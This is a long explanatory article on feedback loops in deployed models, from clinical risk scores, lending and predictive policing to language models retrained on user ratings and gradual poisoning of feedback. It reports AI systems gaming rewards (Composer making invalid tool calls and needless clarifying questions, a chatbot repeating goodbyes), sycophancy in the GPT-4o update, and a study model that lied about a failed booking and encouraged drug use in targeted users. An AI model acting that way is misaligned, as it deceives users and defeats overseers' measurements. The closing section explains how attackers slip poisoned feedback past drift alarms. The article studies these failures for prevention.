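Here h(ρ) is the share of patients who have the bad outcome when doctors act on a score of ρ. A higher score prompts more treatment, so h falls as ρ rises, and there is exactly one score z for which h(z) = z. Liley and colleagues prove that if the slope of h at z is −1 or steeper, the scores generally end up alternating between two values. This happens in the septic shock example because doctors' response changes abruptly at the threshold. The first version predicts 60%, the next predicts 30%, and later versions keep alternating, with patients left untreated whenever the prediction is 30%.

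The scores can settle if the response is more gradual. Suppose the amount of treatment rises steadily with the score, so that h(ρ) = 0.6 − 0.5ρ. Successive versions then predict 60%, 30%, 45% and 37.5%, approaching 40%. A score of 40% is performatively stable and perfectly calibrated, but a doctor might easily misread it as the risk of leaving the patient untreated, which is still 60%.

A better training method doesn't solve this. Liley and colleagues construct a case in which each new version of a model would be more accurate than the last if nobody acted on its scores, but becomes less accurate when people do. They also show that even scores that stop changing between versions don't generally direct limited treatment to where it would prevent the most harm.

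These results assume that each version learns only from the latest batch of patients, that the batches are alike, and that doctors always respond to a given score in the same way. A developer who kept old records would probably see smaller swings, but would be mixing data from patients treated under different scores. Retraining treats every inaccuracy as a change in the population, although Liley and colleagues note that when an old model becomes inaccurate, it is hard to tell whether the population has changed or the model has changed the outcomes.

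The problem disappears if nobody acts on the score, for example if a surgeon uses it only to tell patients what to expect. Otherwise, the developer needs to model the effects of treatment or have some patients treated without the score, which is ethically difficult.

### A national score in Scotland

Scotland's health service has had to deal with this problem in its SPARRA score, which estimates a person's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months. Public Health Scotland calculates the score every month for about 80% of residents, and family doctors can look up their patients' scores. Version 3 came into use in 2012–13, and the agency left its formula unchanged for a decade.

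In *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) trained version 4 of the tool on the records of 4.8 million people from 2013 to 2018. Version 4 has an AUC of 0.799, compared with 0.781 for version 3. That small difference matters at a national scale. About 4,000 more people went on to have an emergency admission among the 50,000 whom version 4 ranked highest than among the 50,000 whom version 3 ranked highest.

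But doctors could see version 3's scores throughout those years. If it gave high scores to people with some risk factor, and doctors responded with closer follow-up, that factor would look less dangerous in version 4's training data. Replacing version 3 could take the extra care away from the people it had helped.

Liley and colleagues propose showing doctors the higher of the two scores. A patient who scores 60% on version 3 and 30% on version 4 would still appear as 60%, so the new version could raise a displayed score but never lower it. In their tests, this slightly worsened AUC and calibration.

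When the two scores differed by more than 10 percentage points, version 4 was better calibrated. But the test data also came from years when doctors could see version 3, so this result doesn't establish that version 4 would predict admissions better after version 3 is withdrawn. The study didn't measure how much doctors' responses to version 3 reduced admissions, so the bias could be large or negligible.

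The same study found that a model trained on data available in May 2014 was still performing as well in 2017, as long as it received up-to-date patient records. Developers who can safely go years without updating a model have fewer chances to introduce this bias. The Vallejos Group's *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland*, an undated web page by members of the development team, describes version 4 as soon to replace version 3 and doesn't mention a combined score.

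### How much accuracy retraining costs

The largest simulation of this problem in hospitals is Vaid, Sawant and colleagues' *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), which used 130,000 intensive-care admissions to Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The researchers set each model's threshold to catch 90% of true cases and measured its specificity, the share of negative cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. They simulated three situations:

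| Situation | Result |
| --- | --- |
| A hospital uses a model that predicts death, then retrains it once | The model loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| A hospital uses a model that predicts acute kidney injury, then builds a new one that predicts death | The new model has 8% to 15% less specificity |
| A hospital uses both models at once | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

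The second result matters even to a hospital that never retrains a model. Kidney injury can be fatal, so a model that helps doctors prevent it also changes which patients die. In an earlier version of the paper, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), the new model's training data contained 1,074 deaths, 404 of which followed a kidney injury. When half of the kidney model's correct warnings succeeded, 185 of those patients survived instead. The new model's AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, but its specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54.

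In the third situation, doctors act on one model's prediction and change the patient's condition, which makes the other model's prediction out of date. This happened rarely when doctors acted on 10% of correct predictions, but more than a quarter of all predictions became invalid when they acted on 75%. In the simulation, acting on one prediction automatically invalidates the other, though in reality a small change in treatment might barely affect it. Vaid and colleagues recommend recalculating every prediction after a change in care.

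All these figures depend on how often doctors follow the model and how often their treatment works. For the first two situations, the 2022 version combines the two into an effective intervention rate, the share of correct alerts that lead doctors to prevent the outcome. If doctors follow half of the correct alerts and treatment succeeds in a tenth of those cases, the rate is 5%. The researchers tried rates from 5% to 75% but did not measure the rate in either hospital.

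Retraining did surprisingly large damage even at the lowest rate. With only 5% of correct alerts preventing a death, one round of retraining cut the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74 and specificity by 39%, from 0.44 to 0.27. Averaged over all rounds, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48 at a rate of 5% and to 0.41 at a rate of 50%, so the damage grew much less than tenfold when the rate did.

A second assumption in the simulation may explain part of this. Doctors are assumed to neglect some patients the model doesn't flag, and 1% of the unflagged patients who would have survived die as a result. Among 1,000 patients, of whom 100 would die, a model with 90% sensitivity and 60% specificity would prevent four or five deaths at an effective intervention rate of 5%. But neglect would kill about five of the 540 unflagged patients who would have survived. The patients who die from neglect have reassuring readings,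 so a model that has to catch 90% of deaths must lower its threshold a lot to include them. Vaid and colleagues write that retraining does harm even without neglect, but their main results include the effect of neglect.

The researchers tried two corrections, and neither fully restored performance. The first gave the model data on which patients doctors had already treated because of a prediction, but the model relied too heavily on this data and did worse on new patients. The second removed those patients from the training data, which leaves fewer examples of the outcome. Both corrections require a record of which predictions doctors acted on, and hospitals often don't keep one. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), the researchers also advise developers to simulate their updating strategy at each hospital before using it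 there.

Since October 2020, St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used CHARTwatch, a model that warns when patients on medical wards are likely to deteriorate. For the poster *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues first surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts to see what effect the alerts had. Clinicians had already expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. They were more likely to take further action when they agreed.

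The team then simulated retraining with values based on these observations. The setting closest to CHARTwatch assumed that the model catches 70% of deteriorating patients and that an alert saves 10% of them. Each round of retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%, but the losses added up over rounds. Five rounds near that limit would lower the AUC by almost 10%, so a hospital that retrains monthly risks a larger drop than one that retrains every few years.

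This is a much smaller loss than Vaid and colleagues found, even though the assumed intervention rate is twice as high. The Toronto estimate is probably the better guide to a typical ward alert because it rests partly on observed behaviour. But it covers only 100 alerts at one hospital, and a chart can't show whether a patient who recovered would have deteriorated without the alert. A more effective alert would also do more damage, so the team simulated rates of 30% and 50%.

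Colacci and colleagues found that, before retraining, it may help to remove every patient who had an alert and did not deteriorate, because the alert may have changed the outcome. This filter also removes many patients who were never going to deteriorate. Suppose 60 of 100 flagged patients would deteriorate without the alert, and the alert prevents deterioration in 6 of them. The filter removes those 6 along with the 40 false alarms. All 54 flagged patients left in the data did deteriorate, so the next model could overestimate the risk. Adam and colleagues' method of discarding all flagged cases avoids this distortion, but it also discards the 54 who did deteriorate.

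Some models don't have this problem. Vaid and colleagues point out that treatment can't change a diagnosis that was already true when the model made it. A model that finds a fracture on an X-ray can't prevent the fracture. The model can still affect later data, for example if patients with the worst fractures get faster care and so recover better than expected.

### Loans that a bank never made

Hospital treatment changes a patient's outcome, but the hospital usually still records it. Lenders often have no outcome to record, because an applicant who is refused a loan can't repay it or default on it. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) describes this as the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are available only for people selected by an earlier decision, such as approved borrowers, hired applicants or patients who had a diagnostic test.

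Suppose 200 people with short credit histories apply for a loan. A loan officer interviews them all and approves the 100 who seem most reliable. Ten of these default. Thirty of the 100 refused applicants would have defaulted, but the bank never learns this. A model trained on the repayment records, which contain nothing about the interviews, estimates a default rate of 10% for people with short histories. If the bank lets the model approve all 200 applicants in a similar group next time, the bank will expect 20 defaults, but about 40 will occur.

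Statisticians can sometimes correct for selection by giving more weight to the kinds of people who are rarely selected. Let D be 1 if the bank observes an applicant's outcome and 0 if not, let π(X) be the probability of observing it for someone with characteristics X, and let L be the model's error on that person. The model's average error over all applicants is then

E[L × D/π(X)].

If the bank approved one in four applicants of a certain kind, each approved applicant counts four times.

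The correction needs two assumptions. The first is that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, selection is unrelated to the outcome. The loan officer's interviews break this assumption, and the bank can't detect that from its data. The second is that people of every kind have some chance of being selected. If a bank refuses everyone with a short credit history, it has no loan outcomes from that group to weight. A feedback loop makes this more likely, because a model that predicts high risk for a group can stop the bank from lending to anyone in it.

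Ulichney and Coston extend the correction to a model applied to a new population. In tests on intensive-care records, their method's estimates were closer to the model's true error than those of methods that corrected only for selection or only for the change in population.

### Crime that police do not see

In predictive policing, each update changes which places are observed. Police use software that draws on records of past crime to decide where to patrol. Officers find crime only where they go, and the software adds what they find to the records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process with an urn model, a standard tool in probability theory.

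Suppose a city has two districts and one police officer. An urn holds a red ball for each crime recorded in district A and a black ball for each one recorded in district B. Every morning the officer draws a ball, patrols the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. The aim is for each district's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

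Suppose an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on any visit to either district, but the records start with 60 crimes in A and 40 in B. Over 1,000 days the officer will spend about 600 in A and 400 in B, and find about 60 crimes in A and 40 in B. The records still show a 60:40 split, so the original allocation looks correct. Ensign and colleagues show that when crime rates are equal, chance determines the final split. If each district starts with ten recorded crimes, A's long-run share of patrols has a 95% chance of landing between roughly 29% and 71%, and more patrolling won't bring it back to half.

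The district with the higher crime rate eventually gets all the patrols. The following run starts with ten recorded crimes in each district. The chance of finding a crime is 10% per visit in A and 20% in B, so B should get 67% of the patrols. The figures show the average course, without random variation.

| Day | Recorded crimes in A | Recorded crimes in B | Share of patrols in B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
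| 0 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 250 | 20 | 40 | 67% |
| 1,600 | 50 | 250 | 83% |
| 5,850 | 100 | 1,000 | 91% |

The allocation reaches the right answer after 250 days and then keeps going, because each extra patrol in B produces more records there.

Ensign and colleagues prove that this happens however small the difference in crime rates. With rates of 10% and 11%, the second district still gets all the patrols in the very long run. But if each district starts with ten crimes and we ignore luck, the second would reach 90% of patrols only after about 350 billion recorded crimes. When the rates are nearly equal, early luck and biased starting records matter far more in this simple model than the difference in rates.

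Real systems also discard old data, which lets recent patrols dominate the records. Ensign and colleagues modeled this by removing each ball from the urn with a 1% chance per day, and ran the model with figures from Oakland, California. The district with the most recorded drug crime had 609 past incidents, while a randomly chosen district had 7. But daily drug use, estimated from health surveys, was 3.69 incidents in the first and 2.36 in the second. The recorded difference was therefore 87-fold, while the estimated difference was about 1.6-fold. Over 1,000 simulated days, the model ended up sending every patrol to the first district, which should have received 61% of them.

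The proposed remedy is to discard some of the crimes that officers find, in proportion to how often they patrol the district. Suppose 10% of patrols find a crime in both districts, but A gets 900 of 1,000 patrols and B gets the other 100. Officers find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The software drops 90% of A's crimes and 10% of B's, which leaves nine in each. This filter is closely related to the weighting used for loans, and it also fails for a district that officers never visit. In simulations with PredPol, a commercial policing system, the predictions varied wildly between runs without the filter. With it, they were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct split.

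Residents also report crimes, and their reports don't depend on where officers patrol. Giving these reports half the weight greatly reduces the problem in the urn model. By the paper's formula, Oakland's busiest district would get 66% of the patrols when paired with the random district (the correct share is 61%) and 60% when paired with the second-busiest (the correct share is 57%). But the formula assumes that residents everywhere report the same share of crimes.

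Later studies have questioned that assumption and others. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of these studies. Akpinar and colleagues simulated crime in Bogotá using only victims' reports, and the software predicted too few hotspots in districts where victims report less. Chapman and colleagues blamed the theory of crime built into the software, but the false hotspots did not form when they removed the feedback from their simulation. Semsar and colleagues reply that this experiment changed the data, not the software, so it doesn't support blaming the software.

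A field trial by Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between days when an algorithm chose the patrol areas and days when human analysts did. This is useful evidence about the algorithm's immediate effect compared with the analysts' choices, but the trial didn't test what happens to patrols after long use, when the urn model predicts problems.

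Semsar and colleagues simulated policing in Baltimore to compare predictive policing with the older practice of sending officers to areas with the most recorded crime. Both had feedback loops. Over 300 simulated days, predictive policing was more accurate and less biased on average, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some settings the loop sent more officers to White neighbourhoods, unlike in the earlier Oakland research. The direction of the bias evidently depends on the city and its records, so a result from one city can't be assumed to hold in another.

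### Items that nobody recommends

Recommendation systems have the same gap in their data, because users can't click on something they never see. Suppose a new video would attract a click from 8% of viewers, while the current favourite attracts 5%. If the platform shows the new video to ten people, there is a 43% chance that none of them clicks. If the platform then stops showing it, the better video's recorded click rate will stay at zero. Showing it to 50 people would reduce the chance of getting no clicks to under 2%.

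Ranking by total clicks creates a different problem, because songs that are recommended more get more clicks. If two equally good songs start with 60 and 40 clicks and the platform recommends them in proportion, the first will tend to keep its lead, just as district A did. Counting clicks per view removes that advantage, as long as both songs still get some views. A platform loses very little by showing an unproven song to a few people, but to get the same information about applicants it would otherwise refuse, a bank has to lend them money.

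## Ratings and user behaviour as a reward signal

Developers of language models turn records of user behaviour, such as a thumbs-up, a kept edit or a follow-up message, into a reward, and training then makes highly rewarded replies more likely. Recommendation systems use clicks in a similar way, but to choose which existing items to show rather than to change what a model writes. This training can go wrong even without an attacker, because a language model can raise its reward without getting better.

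### From a reaction to a reward

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how Meta used the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from its Meta AI chatbot:

1. The team collected a million replies and labelled each one 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if not. Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, so the team oversampled those until they made up 10% of the data.
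2. It trained a small language model on these labels to estimate the probability that a reply will get a heart. This is the reward model.
3. The chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and the team trained the chatbot towards the best one. Other reward models scored helpfulness and safety, and a penalty discouraged the chatbot from moving far from its original behaviour.

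Training needs scores for replies that no user has seen, which is why Meta needed a reward model and couldn't simply count hearts.

Many developers train reward models on comparisons instead. A rater picks the better of two replies, and the reward model learns scores that fit these choices. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that raters prefer reply y to reply y′ is 1/(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′))), where r is the reward. A reply that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being chosen.

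Follow-up messages are harder to score. In a sample of 10,000 exchanges, *WildReward* (2026) found that about 82% of the users' next messages expressed no explicit opinion of the reply, 17% were negative, and very few were positive. Some users also complained when the model had rightly refused a request. Han and colleagues found the same bias in their heart model, which sometimes gave low scores to valid refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward to counter it.

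### Who reacts

Most users never rate anything. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites feedback rates of 0.5% to 5% for deployed language models, with 10- to 30-fold differences between topics. In its simulation, dissatisfied users respond up to ten times as often as satisfied ones.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 replies satisfy the user. If 1% of satisfied users press thumbs-up and 10% of dissatisfied users press thumbs-down, the developer gets 6 positive ratings and 40 negative ones. Then 13% of the ratings are positive, although 60% of the replies satisfied the user. Weighting each topic by its share of all conversations corrects for some topics attracting more ratings than others, but not for dissatisfied users rating more often than satisfied ones within a topic.

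The people who rate conversations can also change over time. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude from late 2024 to late 2025. It looked for conversations in which Claude could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming a story of persecution or writing the user's every message to a romantic partner. The share of such conversations rose over the year but stayed below 10%.

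Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the model, its users or the subset who leave ratings changed. Better models may prompt fewer complaints about ordinary mistakes, so that a larger share of the remaining complaints comes from personal conversations. A developer who retrained on these ratings would unintentionally shift the model towards a different group of users.

These conversations also received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. That is worrying for anyone who uses these ratings as a reward, but it doesn't show that users liked the distortion itself. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

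### What Meta's chatbots learned

Han and colleagues tested three versions of the chatbot on live users, with at least a million prompts for each. The versions differed only in how much weight training gave to the heart reward:

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in rate of hearts | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | baseline | −4% | −16% |
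| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart to close a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. The version trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who were still talking. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

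The 28% gain in hearts is small in absolute terms, from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages. Over the same number of messages, replies containing "bye" rose by about 2,000.

Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests, and hearts increased after training. But the chatbot had learned to get hearts in ways that made it less helpful. This problem could not have shown up in the correlation, because none of the ten earlier versions had been trained directly to get hearts.

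Another Meta team decided against training directly on such signals. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, report on the chat characters that Meta offers on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They built models to predict thumbs-up and whether a user would continue the conversation, and found four biases:

- Users tend to skip a clarifying question and reward the final answer, so the thumbs model favoured wordy answers over questions.
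- Thumbs-up tend to come at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings differs between uses such as romantic role play and image generation. A reward model can therefore predict ratings by recognising the type of conversation, without judging the reply.
- Satisfaction with earlier replies affects the score of the latest one.

The team used these predictions only to help select example replies for training. Its main reward came from paid annotators, but that reward could also fail. On users' prompts, the reward model usually preferred a new version's reply over the old version's in 50% to 65% of comparisons. This win rate jumped to 70.7% for version 12, but in the live test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9% and the share of users who engaged at all barely changed. On prompts from internal testers, version 12's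 win rate was only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

Seven of the eight publicly released versions raised engagement, so the method usually worked as intended. Higher engagement doesn't necessarily mean that users benefit from spending more time talking to a chatbot.

Correcting the reward model doesn't always remove an unwanted behaviour. Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model, but the average number in the chatbot's replies still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The chatbot was copying the style of earlier turns in its training conversations. Earlier versions had written some of those turns, so a behaviour can pass from one version to the next without being rewarded.

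### Why a small preference grows

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a formula for how training on a reward changes this or any other behaviour. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

For a given prompt, let r(y) be the reward for reply y, and let g(y) be 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if not. Training tries to raise the reward while staying close to the starting model, and β measures how strongly it favours reward. The ideal result multiplies the starting probability of each reply by e^(βr(y)), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Theorem 1 follows:

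E_new[g] − E_start[g] = Cov_start(g, e^(βr)) / Z, where Z = E_start[e^(βr)].

Training changes how often the behaviour occurs in proportion to the covariance between the behaviour and the exponentially weighted reward, measured on replies from the starting model. The behaviour becomes more common if replies that show it tend to have a higher weighted reward.

Suppose a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The starting model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time. The reward is 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting, and β = 1.

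- The exponential weights are e¹ = 2.72 for agreement and e⁰ = 1 for correction.
- Z = 0.2 × 2.72 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.34.
- The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (2.72 − 1) = 0.275.
- The change is 0.275/1.34 = 0.205.

Agreement therefore rises from 20% to about 40%. With β = 2 it would reach 65%. A model that starts out more likely to state the facts correctly is less affected. If it agreed only 1% of the time, training with β = 1 would raise that to 2.7%.

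A reward model can score corrections higher on average than agreement even if raters usually prefer agreement. Suppose raters compare one agreeing reply with ten different corrections. They prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time against nine of them, but only 1% against the tenth, which is excellent. Shapira and colleagues prove that, when the reward model fits the raters' choices exactly, the average reward gap equals the average log-odds of these preferences. Here that average is slightly negative (−0.09), so corrections receive a higher reward on average, because the raters' strong preference for the tenth correction outweighs their mild preference for agreement over the other nine.

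One study measured how often public reward models favour agreement with a user's mistaken belief. It added such a belief to factual questions, generated 64 replies to each question that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored the replies with the reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the endorsing replies had the higher average reward.

The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies produced more sycophancy on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less on the others. This supports the theory's main prediction, though the questions were designed to invite sycophancy and the rewards came from reward models rather than live users.

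Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀)),

where m₁ and m₀ are the average exponential weights of agreeing and correcting replies. In the Sydney example, λ = log(2.72/1) = 1. This cancels the reward for agreeing and returns agreement to 20%, but it doesn't remove the sycophancy that was there before training.

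The researchers didn't test this penalty, although they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar one reduced sycophancy. The penalty also requires software that can detect during training when a user is wrong and whether the reply agrees with them. If that software makes mistakes, the model may learn to exploit them.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the reply, as with thumbs-up buttons, since people may favour answers that match their own mistakes. If the conjecture is right, user ratings are a riskier reward than independent annotators' judgements.

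### How much raters favour agreement

Human raters favour agreement less than this theory might suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human comparisons. In each, the preferred and rejected replies were most often equally agreeable. When they differed, raters preferred the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in two collections and 52% in the third. This preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right.

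A weak preference can still change a model's behaviour noticeably if training weights the reward heavily enough. A 59% preference corresponds to a reward lead of 0.36. In the Sydney example, this lead would raise agreement from 20% to 26% with β = 1, and to 43% with β = 3.

The source of the ratings also matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared how often raters preferred the more agreeable and the less agreeable of two replies to mistaken moral or interpersonal claims. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, raters preferred the more agreeable reply more often, by 23.4 percentage points. The gap was only 3.4 points among crowdworkers told to choose as if they had written the request, and in a collection designed to capture diverse values, raters preferred the less agreeable reply more often, by 2.3 points. This fits the conjecture that people are more lenient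 when rating replies to their own prompts, but the collections also differ in their questions, models and instructions.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic. The main account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025).

The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI already combined rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and one of the changes added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

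Before release, the update did well in offline tests, including most tests of its behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to some users and compares their reactions with those of users on the old one. The small group who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o before, but nobody explicitly flagged it during this testing, and no test required for release measured it. OpenAI gave the favourable test results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

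- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began the release.
- **Friday 25 April:** The release was complete.
- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of monitoring early use, user feedback and internal signals, OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the problem.
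- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The model had flattered users, but it had also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI is much less certain about the cause than about these events. Its "early assessment" was that the changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have contributed to sycophancy when combined. It believed they had together weakened its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI doesn't report retraining the model without the thumbs reward, so its account doesn't establish how much of the problem the ratings caused. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier OpenAI statement, said more bluntly that the company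 had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Adding a new reward can weaken the effect of an existing one. Suppose the main reward favours correcting the user by 1 point and user ratings favour agreeing by 1.5 points. If the main reward has 80% of the weight, correction leads by 0.5 points. If the two have equal weight, agreement leads by 0.25 points and training starts to favour it. OpenAI hasn't published the weights it gave its rewards.

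Later evidence makes the suspicion about memory more plausible. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. They did not test the GPT-4o update.

The A/B test was weak evidence because some of its metrics measured the kind of user reaction that training had rewarded. OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model that has learned to please people should do well on all three.

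OpenAI promised to:

- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good;
- add tests for sycophancy to its release process;
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early;
- improve its offline tests and A/B experiments;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

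OpenAI's first statement also promised to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help if the company can measure satisfaction separately from habit. According to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of ChatGPT's success. Those rates may not distinguish satisfaction from habit, because a user who depends on flattery may also return every day.

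### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor's system for retraining its coding model, Composer, is much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that the company collects billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from users' sessions and converts users' responses into rewards. It then adjusts the model, tests it for serious regressions and releases it. Each cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. Because the cycle is so short, nearly all the feedback concerns the version that Cursor is about to update, which reduces the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

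In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, the post gives no sample sizes or margins of error, and two of the measures are close to what Cursor rewards. Cursor has since released Composer 2 and 2.5, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports.

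Training also taught Composer two ways to avoid bad scores. The first involved tool calls, the commands the model uses to read files or run programs. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so these examples never received a negative reward, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. If success earned 1 and failure −1, a task with a 20% chance of success would earn −0.6 on average, which is worse than the 0 for a discarded attempt. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

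In a second, subtler evasion, Composer learned to ask needless clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so code it never wrote couldn't lower its score. Without a fix, the rate of edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor caught the problem through monitoring, including a chart of the percentage of edits over time, and changed the reward to stabilise the behaviour.

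By contrast, Meta's heart reward made its chatbot ask fewer questions. Clarifying questions are useful in moderation, so a developer can watch for a sudden rise or fall in how often the model asks them, without having to predict which one a reward will cause.

### What users notice

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward gaming is a bigger risk with live users but also harder to hide. A model that cheats in a simulated test just gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get work done and will object, so each attempt to game the reward becomes a kind of bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must improve the model.

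That condition is the argument's weak point, because in both of Cursor's examples the reward failed to capture what users wanted. According to the post, which doesn't mention any complaints, Cursor caught the needless questions through monitoring. Still, the argument is stronger for coding than for conversation, because a programmer can run the code and see that it fails.

The GPT-4o case partly supports Cursor too. Within days of the full release, user feedback helped expose a problem that offline tests had missed. But the smaller group of users in the A/B test had liked the same model. Users' reactions can therefore reveal a problem after release but miss it in a test beforehand, particularly when users enjoy the faulty behaviour.

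Users can't see some faults. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a small language model trained on ratings from simulated users. In one test, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that always returned an error. The user couldn't see the error, and admitting it tended to earn bad ratings. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.

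In another test, the model acted as a therapist. Some simulated users gave good ratings when it encouraged harmful behaviour, such as drug use, while the rest rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and gave it only to them. Average ratings would do little to expose this problem, since 98% of users still got appropriate replies and the other 2% rated the harmful ones highly.

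These manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training data improved their test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another language model to filter out problematic conversations worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Other language models played all the users, and the researchers call one of their scenarios unrealistic, so the experiments show that training can produce manipulation but don't measure how often this happens in deployed products.

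The Claude ratings, which came from real people, have a similar limit. Ratings were well below average for conversations with signs that the user had acted on the assistant's advice and regretted it, but above average for those with signs that the user had adopted a false belief. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people may not notice when their view of reality is distorted. They also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Selecting replies with it neither increased nor reduced the distorting behaviour by much, so it avoided the bias in the raw ratings but did not correct the problem.

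## Gradual poisoning through user feedback

Some users give misleading feedback on purpose. A spammer wants a mail filter to accept junk, and a fraudster might want a chatbot to repeat a false story about a company. In gradual poisoning, such users supply this feedback slowly or in small amounts so that no single update looks abnormal.

Attackers need only ordinary accounts to gradually poison a model through user feedback. They choose what to type and how to rate the replies, but they can't write the replies or edit the training data. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) describes such attackers as having permission to append data but not to overwrite it. Someone with direct access to the training data can do more damage, so experiments that assume this access overstate what a user can do.

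### Why small steps go unnoticed

A simple way to look for poisoning is to compare each batch of feedback with the one before and raise an alarm after a large jump. A mail provider might find that users normally mark 2% of the messages from a certain group of senders as "not spam". Its alarm goes off if that rate rises by more than 10% (that is, from 2% to above 2.2%) in a week. The attackers raise the rate by 5% a week:

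| Week | Rate of "not spam" marks | Change from previous week | Change from week 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.0% | | |
| 2 | 2.2% | +5% | +10% |
| 10 | 3.3% | +5% | +63% |
| 26 | 7.1% | +5% | +256% |
| 52 | 25.3% | +5% | +1,164% |

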